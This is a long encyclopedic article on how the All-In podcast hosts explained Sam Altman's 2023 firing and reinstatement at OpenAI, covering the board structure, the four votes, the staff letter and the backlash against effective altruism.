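# The All-In Podcast on Sam Altman's firing and return at OpenAI

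## The podcast, the OpenAI board and the five days in November 2023

All-In is a weekly podcast on which four technology investors, Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg, talk about business, technology and politics. OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board of directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and five days later it agreed to take him back. All-In released no episode that week. The hosts discussed the events on 1 December, in about the last 26 minutes of episode 155.

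The hosts blamed the firing mainly on an inexperienced board and an unworkable structure. Many other people in technology blamed some directors' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose concerns include disasters from advanced AI. The former directors have since said they fired Altman because they could no longer trust what he told them.

### The hosts and whom they knew

All-In began in March 2020. Calacanis was a technology reporter who became known as an investor after backing Uber early. Palihapitiya is a former Facebook executive who later founded the investment firm Social Capital. Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal and later co-founded Craft Ventures. Friedberg is a former Google executive who builds and funds companies in agriculture and biology. The newsletter Newcomer has called All-In the second-most popular technology podcast.

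The All-In Podcast's standing in Silicon Valley is easier to establish than its audience. Julia Black, who profiled the show for The Information, described it as a podcast that half of Silicon Valley loves and the other half loves to hate. A person familiar with the production told Black that the hosts used it to win business, find deals and impress investors in their funds. Black's editor, Jon Steinberg, called the four hosts "representative of an important branch of Silicon Valley power brokers" in The Information's weekend newsletter. The show's reach later extended to politics. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* (Sayre and Simonetti, 2025) described the hosts touring the White House after an interview with the Treasury secretary.

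Three of the four hosts had personal connections to people on several sides of the dispute. Palihapitiya had worked at Facebook with Adam D'Angelo, who sat on the board that fired Altman, and with Bret Taylor, who became chairman of the board that replaced it. Calacanis knew Altman socially. Sacks was an ally of Elon Musk; he had worked with Musk at PayPal and helped him during the takeover of Twitter in 2022. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left its board in February 2018, and by November 2023 ran a competitor, xAI. The hosts were also start-up investors, who normally expect investors to have seats on the board, and OpenAI's investors had none.

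### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people can, benefits all of humanity. Donations did not cover the cost of computing power, and in March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit.

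Investors and employees therefore held claims on a share of future profits, but these claims gave them no say over who ran the company. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), by the nonprofit law specialists Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, traces the chain of control. The nonprofit owned a small company that managed, as general partner, the partnership in which employees and outsiders had invested. That partnership was the majority owner of another company, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The small company managed that one too, so the nonprofit's directors controlled all three entities. The operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

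The rules also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial interest at any one time. Only directors without a financial interest could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

Lawyers disagree about what this required of the directors in a crisis. Aprill and colleagues hold that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. On that view, directors who were less and less able to supervise the chief executive were right to act. Practising lawyers writing in LegalTech News (2024) doubted that the law lets a board put the interests of "all of humanity" first and disregard those of investors and employees. OpenAI's paperwork supports the first reading. Every investor and employee had signed an agreement that the company's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake, and the documents opened with a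 large purple box stating this.

OpenAI replaced that arrangement in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the corporation's directors and held 26 percent of the equity at the time of the change.

### Six directors and four votes

The nonprofit's board had eight members in March 2019 and grew to nine in 2021. Three members resigned in 2023: the investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. Their seats were still empty in November.

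| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the removal | After Altman's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Its target | Chief executive, no board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman of the board | None | Back at the company, no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it, later recanted | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
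| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at a Georgetown University research centre | Voted for it | Left the board |

The board never published a vote tally, and its announcement named Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner only as the remaining directors. All four must have voted to remove Altman. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague by written consent, without a meeting or any warning. The board had six members, so a majority was four, and the other two were Altman himself and Brockman, who was kept out of the deliberations. Four votes would not have been enough on the earlier board of nine, where a majority was five.

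Sutskever was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors with no equity in it. LegalTech News, like most accounts of the affair, criticises the four because they had little experience of governing a large organisation and none of them represented the people whose money was at stake. That lack of representation was deliberate.

### Effective altruism and the two directors

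Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford and charity researchers in the United States. Its early advice was mostly about which charities save the most lives for a given sum and how much of one's income to give. Part of the movement later argued that preventing the worst catastrophes matters even more, because so many future lives depend on it, and ranked advanced AI near the top of its list of risks. That part has funded a good deal of research on AI safety and AI policy. Membership is loose, so someone with a "tie" to EA might work for an EA organisation or might only have read a book and given to malaria charities. The movement's reputation was at a low point in November 2023. At the start of that month, a New York jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency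 trader who had been among its best-known donors, of fraud.

Toner's ties to effective altruism were professional. Before moving to Georgetown, she had worked at Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, which had also funded the launch of the Georgetown centre. Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of that partnership. He left in 2021, the year Toner joined. McCauley had been a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. She was an OpenAI director by March 2019, when OpenAI listed her and Karnofsky among the board members who were not employees.

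Toner and McCauley had real connections to EA, including positions of some responsibility in its institutions, but they cast only two of the four votes to remove Altman. Sutskever and D'Angelo had held no comparable posts in the movement, and the removal needed both of their votes.

### 17 to 22 November

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call around midday on Friday, California time, a few minutes before the public did. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also had about a few minutes' notice. OpenAI (2023) attributed the decision to a "deliberative review process" which had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no example. They named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive, and wrote that Brockman would step down as chairman but remain an employee. Brockman resigned within hours, and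 three senior researchers resigned after him.

By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return and the board was discussing it with him. According to press reports, the directors agreed in principle to step down, then let a deadline pass. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the board appointed Emmett Shear, who used to run the video-streaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. In response, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

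The employees' letter appeared on Monday 20 November. Its signatories threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. They also wanted Brockman back, and Taylor and Hurd appointed as independent directors, Mobile World Live reported. The letter had about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories also accused the directors of telling the company's managers that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with" its mission.

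Sutskever was one of the signatories. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X that day, in a post quoted by The Peak. He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do what he could to reunite it, Fortune (2023) reported. Until then, press accounts had cast him as the ringleader. After he changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were left holding out against nearly the whole staff.

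It is hard to know how much of the letter was loyalty to Altman. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares to investors in a tender offer led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The firing stopped the sale. Aprill and colleagues thought that the protest "may have meant more" if the signatories had not stood to gain from that valuation. Employees also had reason to sign because they faced working at a company with no leadership and few colleagues left, and they risked little by threatening to leave when Microsoft was offering them jobs. Whatever their motives, their signatures decided the outcome. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the lawyers in LegalTech News concluded that the real power lay with him, through the staff, the investors and his network of friends.

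Late on Tuesday 21 November, already Wednesday on the east coast, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Taylor would chair a new initial board with Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Taylor had co-led Salesforce and had chaired Twitter's board during its sale to Musk. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. The tender offer went ahead. OpenAI confirmed the new arrangements on 29 November, two days before All-In returned to the subject.

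### When All-In covered it

All-In's episode 152, *Real estate chaos, WeWork bankruptcy, Biden regulates AI* (2023), came out on Friday 3 November, two weeks before Altman's firing. Its notes list a segment of about twenty minutes on President Biden's executive order on AI and on regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain.

Episode 153, All-In's *In conversation with Jared Kushner* (2023), came out on 11 November, also before the firing. It is mostly an interview about Israel and Gaza, but it closes with a segment on a "big week in AI". The segment's topics include OpenAI's first developer conference, held on 6 November, and the launch of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI. Anonymous sources later told Bloomberg that a dispute between Altman and Sutskever over how fast to commercialise the technology had reached a crisis point at the conference.

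Episode 154 falls between the Kushner interview and the December episode. On a weekly schedule it would have appeared around 17 November, the day Altman was fired, so it could have covered at most the first hours of the crisis, before the letter, the Microsoft offer and Altman's return. The hosts said on air in December that they had taken the crisis week off.

By the time the hosts discussed the firing, Altman had been back for more than a week. The segment starts 1 hour and 41 minutes into All-In's *In conversation with Tucker Carlson, plus OpenAI chaos explained*, after a long interview with the former Fox News presenter. The show notes for the segment link to OpenAI's announcement of the new board, its page on the company's structure, posts by Taylor and Palihapitiya, and a Reuters report that a research breakthrough had led to the firing. They also link to an article about Altman's houses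 and an essay by the investor Paul Graham on fundraising. None of the links leads to a statement by the directors who had voted Altman out.

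## What the hosts said: an incompetent board, a share sale and a research breakthrough

All-In released nothing during the crisis week, but three of its hosts commented elsewhere. On the evening of 17 November, Calacanis streamed an emergency episode of his other podcast, This Week in Startups, live on X and YouTube with the entrepreneur Sunny Madra. It came out as *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI, chaos ensues!* (2023).

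The two men declined to discuss rumours about Altman's private life and looked for a business reason for his firing. They considered the data OpenAI had used to train its models, a security breach that Altman might have played down, and the question of who really owned the company. Calacanis also raised Altman's deal-making. As he understood it, Altman had backed the device maker Humane and the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, and might have been planning a device with the designer Jony Ive. Calacanis said he knew "for a fact" that OpenAI had given many start-ups early access to its technology. If Altman had a stake in any of them, that was a conflict of interest. Calacanis did not find this shocking, and quoted the Silicon Valley saying "no conflict, no interest".

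Calacanis first put the chance that conflicts of interest explained the firing at 70 percent. Then the journalist Kara Swisher posted that her sources described a dispute over profit, the nonprofit mission and the speed of development. Calacanis then gave 50 percent to the "Franken structure", his term for a charity on top of a business, and 30 percent to conflicts and deal-making. Madra put 90 percent on the structure. The governance explanation was that an inexperienced board in an unworkable structure had acted hastily, and it began partly as a guess on the first night.

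Some of the other guesses that evening soon proved wrong. Calacanis assumed that Sutskever had sided with Altman, and concluded that the three outside directors must have fired Altman by themselves. He thought OpenAI could manage without Altman in the short to medium term, because Altman had already made the important deals. He also suggested that someone might have hidden a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the board, and said it would make a great movie.

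### What Sacks and Palihapitiya wanted instead

By the Sunday, Sacks had proposed a remedy in a post on X, which Lichtenberg (2023) quoted in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Sacks wanted Altman back in his job, a board of "founders and investors who have skin in the game", and the nonprofit turned into a C-corp, the ordinary American form of company. He also wanted Musk to receive shares for having put in the first $40 million or more. Lichtenberg read the post as a sign that Silicon Valley was tired of "Doomers" and of nonprofits. The post does call for converting the nonprofit, but it does not mention AI risk.

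Sacks then joined Calacanis and Madra on the This Week in Startups episode *OpenAI Chaos Continues with Sunny Madra and David Sacks* (2023), which listings date to 20 or 21 November. Its chapters cover the board's failures, Altman's lack of a normal incentive package and "why you shouldn't innovate on corporate structure". In its summary of the episode, This Week in Startups compares the firing with that of Steve Jobs and with the Theranos scandal. It adds that, although employees threatened to resign, staff on work visas might have been unable to leave even if they wanted to.

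Palihapitiya posted "A Short History of OpenAI" on X on 20 November, eleven days before the hosts discussed the affair together. According to LatestLY, he too recommended proven corporate structures, for nonprofits as much as for businesses. He also suggested that Sutskever might have acted because Altman was "pushing to commercialize too quickly".

### The December episode, host by host

The four hosts discussed OpenAI in All-In's *In conversation with Tucker Carlson, plus OpenAI chaos explained* of 1 December 2023, after Carlson had left. At the start, Sacks wondered whether the story was stale, but Friedberg and Palihapitiya thought it was far from over. A machine-made transcript, Fireflies' *All-In Podcast E155*, mistakenly attributes most of what Sacks said to Carlson.

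Palihapitiya first argued that the employees had a financial motive. He said they realised that without its business leaders the company would lose its value and the tender offer at an $86 billion valuation would fall through, so they acted in their own interest and got the leaders back. He called this the economically rational choice for the staff and for Altman and Brockman.

This explanation covers only Altman's return, and Palihapitiya was clear that he had none for the firing. It is also incomplete. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reported that the investors' stakes might become worthless if Altman went to Microsoft. The employees' shares would have been in the same danger, so leaving as they had threatened would have destroyed what they were supposedly protecting. The letter makes sense as a defence of the share sale only if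 the signatories expected the directors to give in or Microsoft to compensate them for their losses, and many may well have.

This account fits Altman less well than his staff, because he had told Congress that he held no shares in OpenAI. The podcast's September 2023 episode, *TED goes woke, Canada's Nazi blunder, AI adds vision*, had already included what its notes call "informed speculation" about what Altman actually owned. In December, Sacks said he had always thought Altman controlled the nonprofit, but that apparently Altman did not.

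Palihapitiya also discussed the personal risk of sitting on OpenAI's board. He said he had told friends on the board, and said publicly, that directors needed excellent lawyers and very good liability insurance. As an example, he said that he and Mark Zuckerberg had signed a transfer of Facebook's intellectual property to an Irish subsidiary for tax reasons. Six or seven years later, long after he had left, the IRS decided that Facebook had misvalued the assets and owed billions. He thought that having a nonprofit above a very valuable business could lead to a similar dispute.

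He was more worried about the board's duty to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI and then, as he understood the reports, to shut off the commercial business. He expected that decision to lead to a court case focused on the directors, and wanted "a gazillion trillion dollars" of insurance for anyone in that position. Altman had come back without a board seat, which Palihapitiya called a masterstroke because Altman no longer had that liability.

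Sacks was the only host with a full theory of the firing. He based it on a Reuters report that a letter to the board had raised concerns about Q*, a research project that allowed a language model to do mathematics. The model could supposedly do only grade-school mathematics, but it was accurate and OpenAI could scale it up with more computing power. Sacks thought Q* was a major step towards AGI because mathematical reasoning matters in physics, chemistry and cryptography. He noted that Altman was said to be in the Middle East at the time, raising billions for a new chip company, and did not think this was a coincidence. He concluded that the board, and Sutskever in particular, had panicked, having already been worried about Altman's side projects.

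Two weeks after treating a hidden breakthrough as material for a film, Calacanis said this locked "the puzzle pieces in place". But Sacks was relying on one news report and a coincidence of timing, and he had no evidence of what Sutskever thought when he voted.

Sacks had more evidence for his account of Altman's return, which he called a "textbook counter coup operation". The staff posted heart emojis and repeated the line that OpenAI was nothing without its people. Sacks took that line as a threat that they could set up elsewhere and leave the company worth zero. He accepted that the staff supported Altman but didn't think their protest was spontaneous. Palihapitiya admired how disciplined it was, with everybody posting the same phrases and hearts. Brockman has since confirmed some of the planning. On The Knowledge Project's *Inside the 72 Hours That Almost Killed OpenAI*, he described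 people designing a backup company at Altman's house on the morning after the firing. Those plans made the threat to leave believable, but they don't prove that anyone organised the protest.

Friedberg had little to say about causes. When Calacanis asked him what Q* could mean scientifically, he did not know enough to answer. He regretted that people were now digging into Altman's houses when the technology was what mattered. He was struck that the employees "basically got their way". He compared this with Musk's mass layoffs at Twitter, which had made other executives think they could cut costs too. He wondered whether employees elsewhere would now band together and make public demands.

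Sacks answered that the tactic was old, and that boards usually give way when more than 90 percent of the staff sign a petition and threaten to leave together. OpenAI's employees also had a large company offering to hire them, which few workforces have. The precedent has held best inside OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports on a later case there, which gives Friedberg some support, although he asked about other companies.

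Calacanis drew the broadest lesson, saying that giving employees shares and letting everyone watch the price rise was "the most perfect structure" anyone had yet devised for an organisation, though he conceded it was also "super imperfect". He pointed out that OpenAI's board had no venture capitalists, so the investors had an interest in the share price but no control. He also said he had been texting with Altman and expected him on the show in the coming weeks.

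Yet Calacanis also made the segment's most generous remark about the directors, which nobody followed up. He said that OpenAI was really two organisations running in parallel, and that firing Altman "might have been the right decision" for the nonprofit but the wrong one for the business and its employees.

### Two directors "from nonprofits"

None of the hosts says "effective altruism" or names Toner or McCauley in the segment. Khosla, another investor, had explicitly blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*.

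The hosts came closest to the subject in two short passages. In the first, Calacanis said this was not a professional board. Sacks began to make an exception for D'Angelo, then said the two others "were from nonprofits" and were not very familiar with such matters. In the second, Sacks guessed that the directors had "good reasons to want to act", based on Sutskever's philosophy of AI safety. He thought their mistake was not defending the decision, and that if they were worried about safety, they should have written a manifesto and explained their values.

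The phrase "from nonprofits" fits Toner's career but describes McCauley's poorly. McCauley had been a charity trustee, but Calacanis himself had introduced her as a technology entrepreneur on 17 November. Neither was new to OpenAI. Toner had been a director for about two years and McCauley for more than four and a half, so both had joined before the launch of ChatGPT. The common complaint that they were inexperienced in governance was fairer.

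Their inexperience cannot explain the decision, because it also needed the votes of D'Angelo and Sutskever, and the hosts vouched for both men. Palihapitiya called D'Angelo, his old colleague, "the best of the best" and said he was "not an irrational, emotional person". He also repeated with approval Musk's description of Sutskever as extremely moral. No one on the show tried to explain how two inexperienced directors could have talked two capable ones into a blunder. Sacks said the board failed as a group, however competent its members were.

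### Was the board incompetent either way?

Sacks supported that verdict by arguing that the directors were incompetent if they had fired Altman without good cause, and also if they had good cause but failed to explain it. People could accept this argument without knowing the real reason for the firing, which made it attractive while outsiders didn't know that reason.

If the directors had cause to fire Altman, their silence shows incompetence only if a competent board would have had no reason to keep quiet. One possible reason had already come up in Calacanis and Madra's emergency episode. A board that accuses a departing chief executive of specific misconduct risks a lawsuit, so companies often say instead that the executive wants to spend more time with family. Directors may also want to protect the people who brought them complaints.

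These reasons justify some caution in public, but they are a much weaker justification for keeping staff and investors uninformed while the company was falling apart. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* described the reasons for the firing as just as confusing after the weekend as they had been on the Friday. The directors needed the cooperation of several hundred employees, and they lost it. Sacks was right on this point. Palihapitiya similarly advised boards that remove a chief executive to show employees the events and the evidence, so that employees can decide again whether to stay and don't resort to conspiracy theories.

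But the dilemma is only about how the directors handled the firing, not whether Altman deserved it. Sacks also said a board should never take such a step without a "smoking gun", and he guessed that none existed because the directors had produced none. That inference is weak, because his own dilemma allows for a board that has good cause and says nothing. A few minutes later, he guessed that the directors did have good reasons.

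Demanding a smoking gun also means assuming that the problem was a single event. The board had written that Altman was not "consistently" candid. On the first night Calacanis and Madra noticed that word and wondered whether the board had become frustrated by the second, third or fourth occurrence of something. A chief executive can lose a board's trust through many small episodes, none of which would look like grounds for dismissal if published alone. Calacanis and Palihapitiya thought the directors should have tried something milder first, such as asking Altman to tell them about his deals in advance or giving him a formal plan for improvement. Whether that was realistic depends on what had already happened between him and the board, which the hosts did not know.

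### Profit and "other agendas"

The second argument was against OpenAI's structure. Sacks said OpenAI had justified its complicated design by the need for a kill switch, a board of "wise elders" with no profit motive who would decide what to do if AGI got out of control. He thought the crisis proved that this does not work. Taking away the profit motive does not make people noble, he said. "They just pursue other agendas, basically political agendas." He argued that profit at least makes people predictable, and cited Adam Smith's remark that we rely on the butcher and the baker for our dinner because serving us is in their interest.

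Directors without shares can still be vain, factional or wrong, but the only other agenda Sacks could point to was a concern with AI safety, which was the board's job. Under its charter, which LegalTech News quotes, OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The same lawyers saw no sign that any director stood to gain personally at the company's expense. They left open the possibility that the directors had acted mainly to entrench themselves as an "effective altruist" bloc, but offered no evidence for it.

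Smith's baker does not settle the matter either, because he has to please customers who can go elsewhere if the bread is bad. OpenAI's founders were worried about harm to people who might never buy anything from the company, and a rising share price does nothing for them. Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, described the structure as an attempt to limit one corporation's control over the technology. The founders built it to resist financial pressure, and the hosts' own account shows how strong that pressure was. They said that the share sale had motivated the staff and that the investors were the loudest voices on X because they could see their investment "going up in smoke". Sacks and Calacanis took this as evidence that profit aligns people, but it is equally good evidence that the founders had been right about the danger.

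Other observers interpreted the events the same way. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that the nonprofit was "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Fortune (2023) reported that the AI researcher Gary Marcus was worried that investors had apparently overpowered a board that was supposed to be in charge. The programmer Simon Willison thought the letter damaged the staff's image too. In *I'm on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board* (2023), he found it hard to see people as building AI for humanity first when 700 of them were ready to join Microsoft the next day.

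These critics agree with Sacks that the structure failed, so his practical conclusion, "look elsewhere", is stronger than his argument about motives. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, also suggests that arrangements like OpenAI's may be poorly equipped to ensure safety. Sacks and Calacanis's remedy was to give shareholders control, but someone who thinks money defeated the board would want directors with better protection from shareholders, or rules from outside the company.

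OpenAI's 2025 restructuring introduced the ordinary shares that Sacks had wanted, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let it go ahead, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the restructuring. The concession the group considers most important requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

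## The explanation that blamed effective altruists, and All-In's part in the backlash

The All-In hosts discussed the affair on 1 December without mentioning effective altruism (EA). By then, other investors and journalists had been blaming the movement for almost two weeks, arguing that directors with EA ties removed Altman because their beliefs about AI risk made them oppose building and selling AI quickly.

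### The case against the directors

Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote in The Information just after the weekend of the firing. He blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication", which he thought could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. Khosla did not name Toner, but he quoted her Georgetown job title as an example of the fancy titles that give people a false sense of understanding start-ups. He also argued that good founders do far more good than bad ones do harm. His firm's stake in OpenAI was at risk that weekend, so he had a reason to be angry whatever the directors believed.

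The attacks on X were cruder and began earlier. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted "E/acc!" on Saturday afternoon, the day after the firing. The term is short for effective accelerationism, a loose online movement that wants technology, especially AI, built as fast as possible and defines itself against EA. Lichtenberg reported that Andreessen also reposted a thread that went back to Matt Parlmer, the founder of a manufacturing company. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt". An e/acc account named Beff Jezos replied that this had always been their plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." The account advised founders to choose boards friendly to e/acc.

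On 19 November, The Economist offered a calmer version in *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023). It divided Silicon Valley into "doomers", many of them influenced by EA, who wanted stricter rules because AI might wipe out humanity, and "boomers", who wanted to speed AI up. The division was also commercial. The "doomers" tended to be the early leaders, with more money and proprietary models, so strict rules would suit them. The "boomers" were more often smaller firms that were trying to catch up and preferred open-source software.

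This is more useful as a description of the industry than as an explanation of the firing. OpenAI was the early leader, so its commercial interests put it with the "doomers". Altman had asked Congress for regulation in May while pushing out new products, and The Economist thought he sympathised with both camps. It called the directors' reasons for firing him unclear.

The Wall Street Journal was less cautious. *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023), published as Altman was returning to his job, blamed EA in a headline that continued "and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI". The summary beneath it presented the firing as a sign of the movement's influence and Altman's return as a sign of its limits.

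### The evidence at the time

The most detailed argument came in a Daily Beast opinion article, *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, but an OpenAI executive then told staff that the firing was not a response to malfeasance, which left the reason for it unclear. The article's argument was that if Altman had done nothing wrong, the directors must have had another motive, and that this was their fear that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

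There was a good deal of circumstantial evidence for this explanation. Toner and McCauley had held posts in EA organisations, and both sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that grew out of an Oxford institute concerned with existential risk. Toner had also spoken at EA conferences. Sutskever had reportedly burned a wooden effigy representing an "unaligned" AI. Emmett Shear, the directors' second choice of interim chief executive, had said in September that he would cut the pace of AI development from "a 10" to a one or two. An OpenAI spokesman also hurt the company's credibility by telling VentureBeat that none of the directors were effective altruists, which was hard to believe of McCauley, a former EA trustee.

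Toner's quarrel with Altman was the most specific piece of evidence. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. They thought the launch of ChatGPT had pushed competitors into cutting corners, and they praised Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, for holding back its chatbot, Claude. During the crisis week The New York Times reported that Altman had confronted Toner about the paper. Capital Brief's *I love you all (except for you)* described her to Australian readers as an "effective altruist" in a fight between EA and e/acc.

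The quarrel shows that a director with EA ties had criticised OpenAI over safety and that Altman minded, but not that she voted to remove him for that reason. In Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023) on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the computer scientist Wei Dai noted that Toner had apologised for only mild criticism. The pseudonymous writer Gwern referred to reports that Altman had then tried to get her off the board. The quarrel over the paper is therefore also evidence of a struggle for control of the board, which someone with no interest in AI risk might have fought too.

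### The objections

People could already see several problems with the explanation in November 2023. The most obvious was that Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes. The Daily Beast's article dealt with this by attributing the fear of AI to all four directors "to varying degrees", but offered no evidence about D'Angelo. In the EA Forum thread, Gwern thought D'Angelo's few public remarks showed concern about the danger, but another commenter looked through his posts on X and found mostly enthusiasm.

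Widening the charge from EA ties to a fear of AI also made it less useful as an explanation, because Altman had expressed that fear himself. He had told Congress that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and people from OpenAI had signed a statement in May that compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war and pandemics. A fear he shared with the directors cannot by itself explain why they fired him. That would also require, for example, evidence that they had given up on his way of handling the risk.

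The directors' own announcement gave Altman's lack of candour as the reason for his removal and did not mention safety. Shear wrote on X on 20 November that he had checked before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. He was hardly a neutral witness, but he was concerned about safety himself and had no obvious reason to hide it as a motive. The choice of Mira Murati as the first interim chief executive also fits the theory badly, because as chief technology officer she was in charge of much of the work that the directors were supposedly trying to slow down.

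These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the explanation. Directors who think a company might build something catastrophic depend heavily on what its chief executive tells them, and they may tolerate less evasion than an ordinary board would. EA beliefs could therefore have made the board more willing to fire Altman without being the reason it fired him. But this is a much milder claim than Khosla's about "religion", and outsiders could not test it that November.

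### Criticism from within the movement

Some of the sharpest criticism of the movement's conduct came from the EA Forum thread. On 2 December Wei Dai wrote that EA seemed to have tried to "play politics" with Altman. In his account, it had given Altman money and credibility in return for a board seat without good grounds for trusting him, had mostly avoided criticising OpenAI, and had then fired him without warning or a chance to defend himself. Unlike Khosla, Dai objected to how the movement had gained and used its influence rather than to the directors' concern about AI. He wasn't sure whether the lesson was to play politics better or to stick more closely to principle.

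Gwern replied that the directors had been weak from the start, because Altman had built OpenAI, helped to choose the board and voluntarily given it the power to dismiss him. Gwern thought Altman was sincere about this until the company became so valuable that he regretted it. Gwern called the four directors "EA" only for the sake of argument and did not really agree with the label. Ryan Carey, another participant, added that the faction worried about AI came close to a majority only because two or three other directors had left and Sutskever had changed sides. If Carey was right, the vacancies on the board mattered at least as much as any plan to infiltrate it.

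Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of EA's founders, was more worried about the outcome. Altman had said in June it was important that the board could fire him. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Ord said in Wired's *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

### Did All-In contribute to the backlash?

The backlash began before the December episode. Andreessen and the e/acc accounts were posting on 18 November, and Khosla's article and the Wall Street Journal's followed within days. On 20 November Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared the crisis with the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's company a year earlier. He reported that the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had used the phrase "EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is e/acc slang for someone who wants to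 slow technology down). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested in *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* that the "real story" might be the movement's outsized influence in Silicon Valley. spiked's *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023) had called EA a cult by 26 November, five days before All-In returned to the subject.

The episode could still have spread the hostility to a larger audience. But the hosts never mentioned effective altruism (EA) by name, so listeners would have had to make the connection themselves. Sacks's post on X during the first weekend had more chance of influencing opinion, but it did not mention EA either.

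No evidence has turned up that All-In influenced the backlash of 2023. Articles from the crisis week were published before the episode came out, so its absence from them proves little. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) credits the show with a great deal of influence on the Trump administration's AI policy but does not mention the OpenAI affair.

It is also hard to say how much the affair damaged EA's reputation, which was already poor. Dai recalled that after Bankman-Fried's collapse in 2022, people inside OpenAI had discussed distancing the company from EA. Bankman-Fried was convicted in November 2023, the same month Altman was fired, so even good polls from before and after that month could not easily separate the effects of the two events.

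Just after Altman's return, the journalist Max Read (2023) argued that executives had found talk of AI catastrophe useful for marketing, recruitment and lobbying, but would go quiet now that it had threatened investors' returns. He also expected people to lose their fear of AI as they got used to chatbots. This second prediction has failed. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She also mentions loud warnings from Altman and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that September. The poll does not measure effective altruism's reputation, though, because people can fear AI and still dislike effective altruists.

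### From "regulatory capture" to "EA Cult Returns"

The hosts were suspicious of AI regulation before the OpenAI affair. They talked about regulatory capture on 3 November 2023, when they discussed President Biden's AI order, and they have used the idea ever since, increasingly against Anthropic.

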